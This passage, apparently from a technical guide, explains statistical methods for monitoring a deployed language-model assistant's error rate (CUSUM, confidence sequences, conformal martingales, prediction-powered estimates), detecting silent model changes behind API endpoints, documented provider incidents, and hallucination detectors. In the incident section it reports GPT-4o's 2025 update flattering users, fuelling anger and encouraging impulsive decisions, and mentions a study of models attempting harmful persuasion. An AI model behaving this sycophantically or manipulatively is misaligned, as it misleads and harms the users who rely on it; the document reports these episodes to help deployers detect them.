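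D = 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.04) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.96) = 0.0163

The detection delay is about h/D = 11.2/0.0163 ≈ 690 checked answers. At 200 checks a day, this takes 3.4 days, during which the assistant gives about 2,700 more wrong answers than it would have at the old error rate.

No other method can detect the change much sooner under the same guarantee. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and a run length of γ requires ln γ units, so even the fastest detector needs about ln γ/D observations. Lorden proved this limit in 1971 for long run lengths and showed that CUSUM reaches it. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a corresponding limit for when the distributions before and after the change are not known exactly. The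 insurer can therefore shorten the delay only by checking more answers, accepting more false alarms, or getting more information from each check.

The table gives the approximate delay in days for different numbers of checks and different rises from 4%. Each entry assumes a chart designed for that rise and a guaranteed year between false alarms.

| Answers checked per day | Rise to 5% | Rise to 6% | Rise to 8% |
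|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 162 | 43 | 12 |
| 200 | 46 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 25 | 7 | 1.8 |

Small rises in the error rate take many checks to detect. A rise to 5% would add 200 wrong answers a day, but at 200 checks a day it would take a month and a half to detect.

The guarantee of a year is also very cautious. By a closer calculation, the average time between false alarms at a threshold of 11.2 is about a century. If the insurer accepts one false alarm a year, a threshold of about 6.6 is enough and would reduce the delay in detecting a rise to 8% to about two days. In practice a team would find such a threshold by simulating unchanged traffic.

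CUSUM's main weakness is that users must specify both error rates in advance. With the scores above, the total tends to rise only if the true error rate exceeds 5.8%. If the rate rose to 5%, the chart designed to detect a rise to 8% would take about seven months to raise an alarm. Wang and Xie describe running several charts in parallel, each designed to detect a different rise. Darabi and colleagues show that running J charts requires adding only ln J to each threshold, or 1.1 for three charts.

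Very scarce labels add another delay. Cao proves that any method that uses only earlier labels to decide when to request the next one must wait for that label as well as accumulate evidence. If it checks one answer in every 100, a change just after a check goes unobserved for 99 answers, which is about seven minutes for the insurer and ten days for a hospital system that makes ten predictions a day.

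Monitoring the inputs can shorten this wait if the change affects them too. In Cao's scheme, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but only the labels can raise an alarm. However, a harmless shift can lead the scheme to request nearly every label. Cao also proves that no use of the inputs can avoid the wait if only the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed.

### Confidence sequences

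CUSUM tests for a specified new error rate, but an insurer may only want to know whether the rate has risen by more than it can tolerate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) introduced a test for this that can be run continuously. Earlier sequential tests raised an alarm at any change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas argued that a shift matters only if it is harmful, whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift. Kamulete had proposed another test for harmful shifts shortly before, but it was meant to be used once, such as at the end of a year.

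The test relies on a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with the stated chance that all of them contain the true value. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but an evaluator can check the result after every answer and stop at any time. Statisticians call such a method anytime-valid.

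The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound U on the error rate at release.
2. After each newly checked answer, compute a lower bound L on the error rate in use, taken from a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the tolerated increase.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The insurer's release test found 80 errors in 2,000 answers, so U is about 5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the test raises an alarm when L exceeds 6%. If the true error rate in use is 8% from the first day, such a test needs at least 1,140 checked answers on average, or 5.7 days. It is slower than CUSUM, partly because it allows for uncertainty in the baseline and ignores rises of less than one percentage point.

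The test requires independent observations and losses with fixed upper and lower limits, such as right-or-wrong verdicts. The source of the observations may change over time, and labels may arrive late or in batches. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested for a rise of ten percentage points in a classifier's error rate. Moving the digits within the image was the only distortion tested that consistently caused an alarm, although it looked the mildest to a human eye.

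If the data source changes over time, the test tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate since monitoring began. A long good period can hide a recent fall in accuracy. If the insurer's assistant has a 4% error rate for 100 days and then an 8% rate, the running average takes another 100 days to reach 6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

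### Conformal test martingales

Right-or-wrong verdicts treat misstating a claims deadline by a day the same as inventing cover for floods, which is a more serious error. Conformal test martingales can use graded scores, such as staff grades from 0 to 10 for the severity of the error in each checked answer. Each new answer gets a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of baseline answers that were at least as bad, with ties broken at random. If 99 of 2,000 baseline answers were worse than the new one, its p-value is about 0.05.

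If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nobody can profit by betting on them. The monitor therefore starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each p-value before seeing it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the money by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a bet on small p-values, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. The average multiplier is 1 if nothing has changed. A theorem that Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that the money ever reaches c times its starting value to 1/c. If the monitor raises an alarm at 100 units, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1%.

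An ordinary conformal martingale grows after any persistent change, even a harmless one. WATCH reduces this problem by giving more weight to baseline cases that resemble current inputs. If customers ask more about floods, the monitor compares new answers mainly with flood answers from the baseline. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps diagnose the cause of an alarm. If the main martingale raises an alarm but the input martingale stays low, the likely cause is concept drift. If both rise, the inputs have probably moved too far from the baseline for reweighting to work.

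Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method on three tabular datasets, limiting both to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the other method. The advantage was much smaller when both methods instead had to average 20,000 cases before a false alarm (the average run length). WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the fastest version of the other method needed 111, 154 and 193. The size of WATCH's advantage therefore depends heavily on the kind of false-alarm guarantee required.

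Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tests whether errors have become more frequent than the limit allows, whereas a martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change in the scores. The WATCH experiments used small neural networks and supplied the true answer for every case, so they do not show how well WATCH would work on an assistant with 1% of its answers checked. Prinster and colleagues later found, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, that their original theorem lacked a condition needed for the p-values to be independent. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

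*E-detectors* (2022) combines betting with CUSUM's ability to restart. Its method guarantees an average run length without requiring exact knowledge of the distributions or independent, identically distributed data. Plain CUSUM is probably the best starting point for the insurer, because its staff can easily understand and simulate it. The other methods become more useful when the baseline is uncertain or the grades record more than right or wrong.

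### Combining human and machine labels

An LLM judge could grade all 20,000 answers a day, but its verdicts contain systematic errors. Prediction-powered estimation uses a small number of human labels to correct for them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = M_all + (H − M_checked)

where M_all is the judge's error rate on answers that no human has checked, H is the human error rate on the checked answers, and M_checked is the judge's error rate on those same answers. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of the unchecked answers and 9% of the checked ones, while the staff find that 4.5% of the checked ones are wrong. The estimate is 10% + (4.5% − 9%) = 5.5%. The judge rejects twice as many answers as it should, but this affects both of its terms and cancels out on average, provided that the staff choose the checked answers at random.

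The correction removes the bias of any judge, but a poor judge adds noise, so the estimate usually multiplies both judge terms by a reliance factor η. If a judge has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and people check 200 answers while the other 19,800 are judged only by machine, full reliance (η = 1) would make the variance of the estimate 2.5 times as large as with the human labels alone. The best value of η, about 0.24, reduces the variance by 17%, which is equivalent to having about 240 human labels instead of 200. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a 2025 result that such a correction saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

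Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Their guarantee against false alarms holds however bad the machine labels are, as long as η at each step depends only on earlier data. In one experiment, they monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from several public benchmarks. Each step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the running error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 530 using true labels alone, and at about step 500 with machine labels added.

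The gain depended on the labelling model. The table gives the average step at which the alarm sounded, first with η fixed at 1 and then with η adjusted based on how well earlier machine labels had matched the true ones.

| Labelling model | η fixed at 1 | η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
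| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

When the method relied fully on the weakest labelling model, the machine labels barely shortened the detection delay. GPT-4.1 with an adjusted η cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170. The researchers used questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had failed as the harder ones, which may have put the related Qwen labelling models at a disadvantage. The default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which most operators would find too high, and a stricter limit would lengthen every delay.

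Machine labels can also help people decide which answers to check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses an LLM's judgements to guide the human checks while keeping the guarantee under continuous monitoring. If the insurer's staff check more of the doubtful answers, they have to give each one less weight in the estimate, or the error rate will appear higher than it is.

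### Estimates without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy without new labels, usually from the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The average confidence of a calibrated model equals its accuracy. If the average confidence of the insurer's assistant falls from 96% one month to 93% the next, the estimated error rate rises from 4% to 7%. This can work when customers ask harder questions and the model's confidence falls accordingly.

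The method fails under concept drift. Suppose the insurer raises the excess on flood claims without updating the searchable index, and 5% of customers ask about it. The assistant keeps quoting the old figure with the same confidence as before. If it used to get 97% of these questions right and now gets none right, its overall error rate rises from 4% to almost 9%, but the estimate stays at 4%.

Like a test on inputs, any estimate of accuracy made without labels misses a change when the correct answers change but the inputs do not. A better confidence score would not help, because a failure of calibration can be detected only with labels.

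More elaborate methods replace calibration with other assumptions. Zhang and colleagues describe one by Schirmer and colleagues (2025), which flags answers that look likely to be wrong and subtracts the share of false flags measured at release. Suppose the insurer's detector, with its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, flagged 12.8% of all answers at release, including 9.6% flagged falsely. If it now flags 15%, at least 5.4% of answers are wrong, provided that any increase in false flags since release is no larger than the share of wrong answers the detector now misses. Checking this condition requires labels. Unfamiliar but harmless questions might increase the false flags and cause a false alarm. After the change to the flood excess, the condition would hold, but the method would raise no alarm because the share of flagged answers would stay the same. In an image-classification experiment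 by Zhang and colleagues, error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The method without labels never raised an alarm, while the one using both kinds of label raised one at about step 760.

### Dependent conversations and uncertain baselines

CUSUM calculations assume that checked answers are independent, and conformal martingales assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains why conversations with a language model satisfy neither assumption. Users change their next question in response to the last answer, the model's answers depend on its earlier ones, and the documents it searches change over time. For example, a wrong answer about flood cover early in a conversation makes a second wrong answer more likely.

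A sample contains less information when its errors are correlated. Suppose the staff read 50 whole conversations of four answers each, and the correlation between errors in the same conversation is 0.5. Their 200 labels then give as much information as 80 independent ones. A monitor that treats all 200 as independent will underestimate how much the error rate varies by chance and raise too many false alarms.

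Some newer methods require a weaker condition than independence. Cao's test needs only that the probability of an error at each check, given everything that has happened so far, stays below the tolerated limit. But whole conversations can violate even this condition. With a limit of 5%, for example, the condition fails if one wrong answer raises the chance that the next is wrong to 50%, even if the overall error rate is only 4%.

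Drawing 200 answers at random from the whole day largely solves this part of the problem. If a day has 5,000 conversations of four answers each, only about three pairs among the 200 will come from the same conversation. But random selection can't remove the effects of causes that last a whole day, such as a faulty document or a storm that brings unusual claims. The checks also measure single answers, while the customer may care more about the result of the conversation. Xie therefore recommends monitoring a score for the whole interaction. For the insurer, the score could record whether the customer ended up with the correct information, even if the assistant corrected itself along the way.

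The guarantee can also fail if the baseline is estimated inaccurately. Darabi and colleagues tested CUSUM in 135 simulated settings, estimating the baseline in each from 100 periods of normal operation. The detector met its target for false alarms in 113 settings. When they allowed for occasional extreme values in setting the threshold, it met the target in 128, and when they also used 200 baseline periods, it met the target in all 135. At the insurer, the true error rate at release could have been as high as 4.9%. If it was, the CUSUM designed for a baseline of 4% would raise a false alarm about every eleven months on average, instead of about once a century. To estimate the baseline to within 0.3 percentage points, the staff would have to check about 16,000 answers. At 200 a day this would take 82 days, during which the error rate might change.

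## Detecting changes in the model behind an unchanged name

The insurer's error rate can rise because customers ask different questions or because the system now answers the same questions differently. To tell these apart, a deployer can regularly test its system on a regression set, a fixed collection of questions with known correct answers. If the results change by more than chance would explain, the system is answering differently.

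This check matters most when another company runs the model. The insurer's assistant reaches its model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The AI developer can retrain the model, reword the standing instructions it adds, change its safety filters or move it to different hardware without changing the model's name.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

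By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to reason, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the fall came from its no longer following that instruction.

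The first version of the study used only prime numbers. In a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". Testing only primes had therefore made a change in the model's usual guess look like a collapse in skill. They also objected to the coding test, which failed any program surrounded by explanatory text and never checked whether the code was correct. They argued that a model's capabilities come from its long, expensive initial training and stay largely the same, while cheap, frequent fine-tuning changes its behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt.

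The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, most of which have a small factor such as 2 or 5, but Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. A model that identifies only composites with small factors and answers "prime" for everything else would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

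Whether a model has changed in behaviour or in capability affects the repair more than the damage. If the insurer's software expects each reply to begin with "covered" or "not covered", a model that starts with a greeting will break it, however accurate its answers about insurance are. Rewording the prompt may restore lost behaviour like this, but not a lost capability.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side under different names, so the 2023 study did not uncover a hidden change. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, came closer to doing so. They tested how ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, and included gpt-5-chat-latest, a name OpenAI can reassign to newer versions. When they repeated the test two months later, that model's behaviour had reversed. They also found nearly twice as much harmful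 behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI's documentation described the API version as a way to evaluate the app's model. The comparison used only 14 conversations for each set-up, but it is a good reason for the insurer to run its regression set through the same route as its customers' questions.

### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, propose a simple statistic for comparing consecutive versions t and t+1 of a system:

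D(t, t+1) = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's normal traffic, and g(x) is the type of outcome the version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, the estimate of D is the share of regression questions whose outcome differs between versions. If 40 of the insurer's 1,000 questions move from "answer" to "ask an agent" and 10 move the other way, D is 5%. Like the total variation distance, D measures only the size of a change, but calculating it also identifies the 50 questions staff should read.

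The statistic does not detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version quotes a flood excess of 500 euros and the new one quotes 250, both have answered, so the question adds nothing to D. Every answer could become wrong while D stayed at zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise pairing it with a score for correctness, and testing each update on a fresh set of questions as well as the permanent one. Chen and colleagues used a similar measure, mismatch, which compares the answers themselves. On a counting task, 77% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, while its accuracy rose from 31% to 48%.

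Some outcomes change by chance, even when the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites same-version disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from the 2023 work on ChatGPT. It recommends a null test, which compares two runs of the same version to measure how much difference chance alone produces. At the insurer, a D of 5% would mean little if two runs of the old version already differed on 4% of questions.

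Using the same questions each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose errors on a 500-question set rise from 20 to 30, because 15 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If the insurer had used a different 500 questions for each version, a difference of at least 10 errors would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Even if none of the 500 outcomes changes, the true share of changed outcomes could be as high as 0.6%, or 120 questions a day.

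Test settings also matter. For *A Calibrated Instrument*, Jerry Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, which can reason before it answers, got steadily worse as the harmful share increased when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. A single score averaged over all the test questions would also have missed the harm, which was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, and a provider's ordinary updates may act differently. But if the insurer's provider shortens the model's reasoning to save money, a regression set run only with full reasoning could miss any resulting decline in its answers.

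### Comparing the outputs of two endpoints

An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests for a particular model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical test to assess whether two endpoints serve the same model. The null hypothesis is P = Q, where P and Q are the distributions of the endpoints' replies to a set of prompts. The test can compare endpoints from different companies or the same endpoint on two dates.

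*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that sends 25 prompts to each endpoint and collects several 50-token replies to each prompt. It compares the two collections of replies using maximum mean discrepancy, the test that Rabanser and colleagues applied to embeddings. The similarity between two replies depends on the number of positions where their text differs. No one has to grade the replies, but the test needs many of them because each is a single random draw.

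Chauvin and colleagues reduce the number of requests by using token probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this perhaps ten times on each occasion. With āᵢ as the average log probability of token i, the test statistic is

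S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

over the n tokens that appeared. Suppose a model used to give two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and now gives them 70% and 30%. The log probabilities have moved by 0.13 and 0.41, so S is 0.27. To detect the same change by counting which token appears, with an 80% chance of success, one would need about 300 replies from each version. Log probabilities also fluctuate from request to request, because the same hardware processes other customers' requests at the same time. To allow for this, the method compares S with its values in random reshufflings of the old and new samples.

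The researchers compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some alterations were as slight as one step of fine-tuning. AUROC measures how well each method distinguished altered models from the originals.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
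| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a substitute that needs only the text of the reply. At a temperature of zero, the setting that should make a model always choose its most probable token, most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny fluctuations in the computation decide between them. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that the same token appears every time. The method searches for such prompts by trying random ones three times each, then sends five of them to the endpoint at least three times a day. If the ties are even and the model has not changed, a single prompt will give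 three identical replies by chance one time in four, but all five prompts will do so only about once in a thousand checks.

### Audits of commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, although a customer might expect a model with published parameters to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details.

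The 2026 audit used tied prompts to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, a rate of roughly 2.4 per endpoint per year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the audits covered different endpoints and used different thresholds. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who had specified the exact version would still have received the new model.

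Both methods respond to any lasting change in the output, including harmless changes caused by new hardware. An alarm gives the insurer a reason to run the regression set immediately, and running it after alarms is far cheaper than running it every hour. Frequent checks need the same control of false alarms as repeated accuracy checks.

Newer audits check whether a reseller is advertising an expensive model and supplying a cheaper one, which it may do for only some requests. If the insurer's model gets 4% of answers wrong and a substitute that gets 14% wrong handles one request in ten, the overall error rate rises only to 5%. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers configure the same model differently, so a difference from a reference copy does not prove cheating. Its test looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. On 26 honest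 endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of requests.

Complete substitution is easier to detect. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have been worth making among 16 commercial endpoints. It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose in given situations, because small changes to the prompt affect a model's wording more than its choice of tool. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

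### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

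The update passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. It also passed a trial in which a small number of users appeared to like the new version. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people often prefer agreeable answers, and user approval had itself helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

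OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

A regression set of neutral questions might have missed this fault too. An assistant that has become more agreeable may still answer "Does my policy cover floods?" correctly but wrongly agree when a customer asks "I'm covered for floods, aren't I?" The insurer's set should include questions phrased to suggest a wrong answer.

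### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and September 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers although the company had not updated the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three overlapping faults in the software that runs them:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
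- A faulty setting occasionally gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word.
- A change to how the software selects tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. Engineers had removed an earlier workaround that, unknown to them, had been hiding the bug.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials on small groups of users all missed the faults. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, which kept its benchmark scores up, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only late in the month. The faults had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Routing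 tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others got none. A deployer that ran its regression set from a single account might have seen nothing wrong.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program appear frozen. A change meant to delete old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity instead deleted it at every later turn, which made the model forgetful. Finally, an instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100 words.

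The second change passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. The third passed weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation. As in 2025, users' complaints prompted the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that one doubted Anthropic had fixed everything. None of the three changes affected the API, so testing the model through the API would not have detected them.

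| Fault | Live from | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) | 30 |
| Misplaced tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Discarded tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, by model | 9 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
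| Limits on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The routing error is the hardest fault for a deployer to find. If 0.8% of the insurer's requests went to a faulty server and all came back wrong, its error rate would rise from 4% to about 4.8%. At 200 checks a day, even a CUSUM chart designed to detect a rise this small would take longer to do so than the fault lasted.

### Pinned versions, gradual release and rollback

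Many providers let a deployer request a dated version of a model instead of the newest one. Pinning a version prevents announced updates from reaching users before the deployer has tested them. But it usually holds only the model's parameters constant, and Anthropic's faults of 2025 arose in the software and hardware that ran the models. The deployer also has to trust the provider to serve the version named, and Together AI's redirection shows that a provider may not do so.

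Pinned versions also expire. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor criticised OpenAI for keeping old versions available for only a few months. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which measured whether models would try to persuade people to do harmful things, reports that Google changed the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice during the study and withdrew the earlier ones. The last version attempted persuasion on the topic of physical violence about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones, so a deployer that had stayed with an old version would also have missed a large improvement in safety.

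When a pinned version nears its end, the deployer can release the new one gradually. Suppose the insurer sends a random 5% of its questions, or 1,000 a day, to a new version that gets 7% wrong, compared with 4% for the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, its staff must check about 900 answers from each version, which takes nine days at 100 a day from each. Over those nine days the new version would give about 270 more wrong answers than the old one would have, compared with 5,400 more if the insurer had switched everyone at once. Both versions serve the same mix of customers over the same days, so a wet winter or a new tariff can't explain the difference. Gradual release limits the harm only if the deployer measures the right thing, as OpenAI's trial with a small group of users showed. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual releases, longer trial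 periods and a broader set of evaluations for any change that might reduce the quality of its models' work.

Rollback, the return to an earlier version, can begin before anyone understands the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. To roll back, the insurer has to keep the earlier standing instructions, document index and settings together with the model version they were tested with. Restoring only one of them may produce an untested combination. The insurer also needs a fallback for faults on the AI developer's side, which it can't reverse itself. It could keep a second model ready that has passed the same regression set, or send the affected kinds of question to its staff until the developer fixes the fault.

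## How hallucination detectors work

A regression set covers only questions whose correct answers the insurer already knows, and staff can check only a small share of the replies to customers. A hallucination detector automatically gives each remaining reply, or each claim in it, a number or verdict that indicates how likely it is to be false or unsupported.

### Unsupported answers and false answers

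The word "hallucination" covers two failures. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, separate faithfulness, which is whether the supplied source supports a claim, from factuality, which is whether the claim agrees with the facts at a given time. An answer can fail one test and pass the other. For example, an assistant that quotes a flood excess of 250 euros from last year's policy, which is still in its index, is faithful to its source but wrong if the excess is now 500 euros. If it answers 500 euros when no retrieved passage mentions that figure, the answer is correct but unsupported.

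A detector of unsupported claims needs only the answer and the passages that the assistant received. It can't tell whether those passages are outdated, so a detector of false claims needs another source of correct information, such as the policies now in force. Checking the facts, however, won't reveal that the assistant guessed if the guess was correct. The insurer should care about unsupported claims as well as false ones, because an assistant that guesses will eventually guess wrong.

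Published hallucination rates depend heavily on which failures the researchers counted. Suppose the insurer's staff examine 1,000 answers of five claims each. In 25 answers they find a false claim that the passages don't support, in 15 a false claim copied from an outdated passage, and in 60 a true claim that the passages don't contain. The hallucination rate is 4% if they count answers with a false claim, 8.5% if they count answers with an unsupported claim, and 10% if they count answers with either. If each of the 40 answers with a false claim contains only one, 0.8% of the 5,000 claims are false.

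The measured hallucination rate depends even more on the choice of questions. *HalluScan* (2026) tested compact models and found rates of 2.5% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, 74% on open questions and 93% on TruthfulQA, a set of adversarial questions.

Detectors' scores are just as hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov took 154 answers in which several people had marked the hallucinated words, and scored one person's marks against the combined marks of the others. The average score was 0.07 if the marks had to match exactly, 0.57 if the measure counted shared characters, and 0.75 if a mark only had to lie within a longer one. A detector that located errors as well as a person does could therefore look useless or good depending on the matching rule.

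### Checking each claim against the source

A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. Suppose the assistant writes, "Your policy covers burst pipes. The excess is 250 euros, and you must report the damage within 14 days." An entailment check has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into three claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, such as "The excess for a burst pipe is 250 euros."
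2. An entailment model, usually a small classifier trained on pairs of sentences, compares each claim with each retrieved passage and returns "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".
3. The detector flags the answer if any claim lacks support, or reports the share of claims that have it.

A passage that gives customers 30 days to report damage contradicts the third claim. If no passage mentions an excess, the detector labels every comparison for the second claim as neutral.

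This check requires only text, so it works with a rented model. Checking three claims against four passages takes 12 runs of a small model and one call to a larger one. The larger model's call probably accounts for most of the delay because it has to write out every claim. Some faster detectors skip splitting the answer into claims and instead mark unsupported words or score the whole answer.

Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. If the answer says that the policy covers burst pipes unless the house has stood empty for 60 days, a careless split produces the claim "The policy covers burst pipes", which the source does not support without the condition. As Belikova and Rykov note, a score for claims therefore reflects both the quality of the splitting and the quality of the verification. An entailment model that reads one passage at a time will miss support spread across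 two passages.

The most serious weakness is a wrong source, because the check approves every answer that faithfully repeats an outdated policy.

### Checking claims by search

A search-based checker also splits the answer into claims, but it looks for fresh evidence on each one. It turns each claim into a query, retrieves documents and asks a language model whether they support the claim. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore are well-known systems that verify claims against outside evidence.

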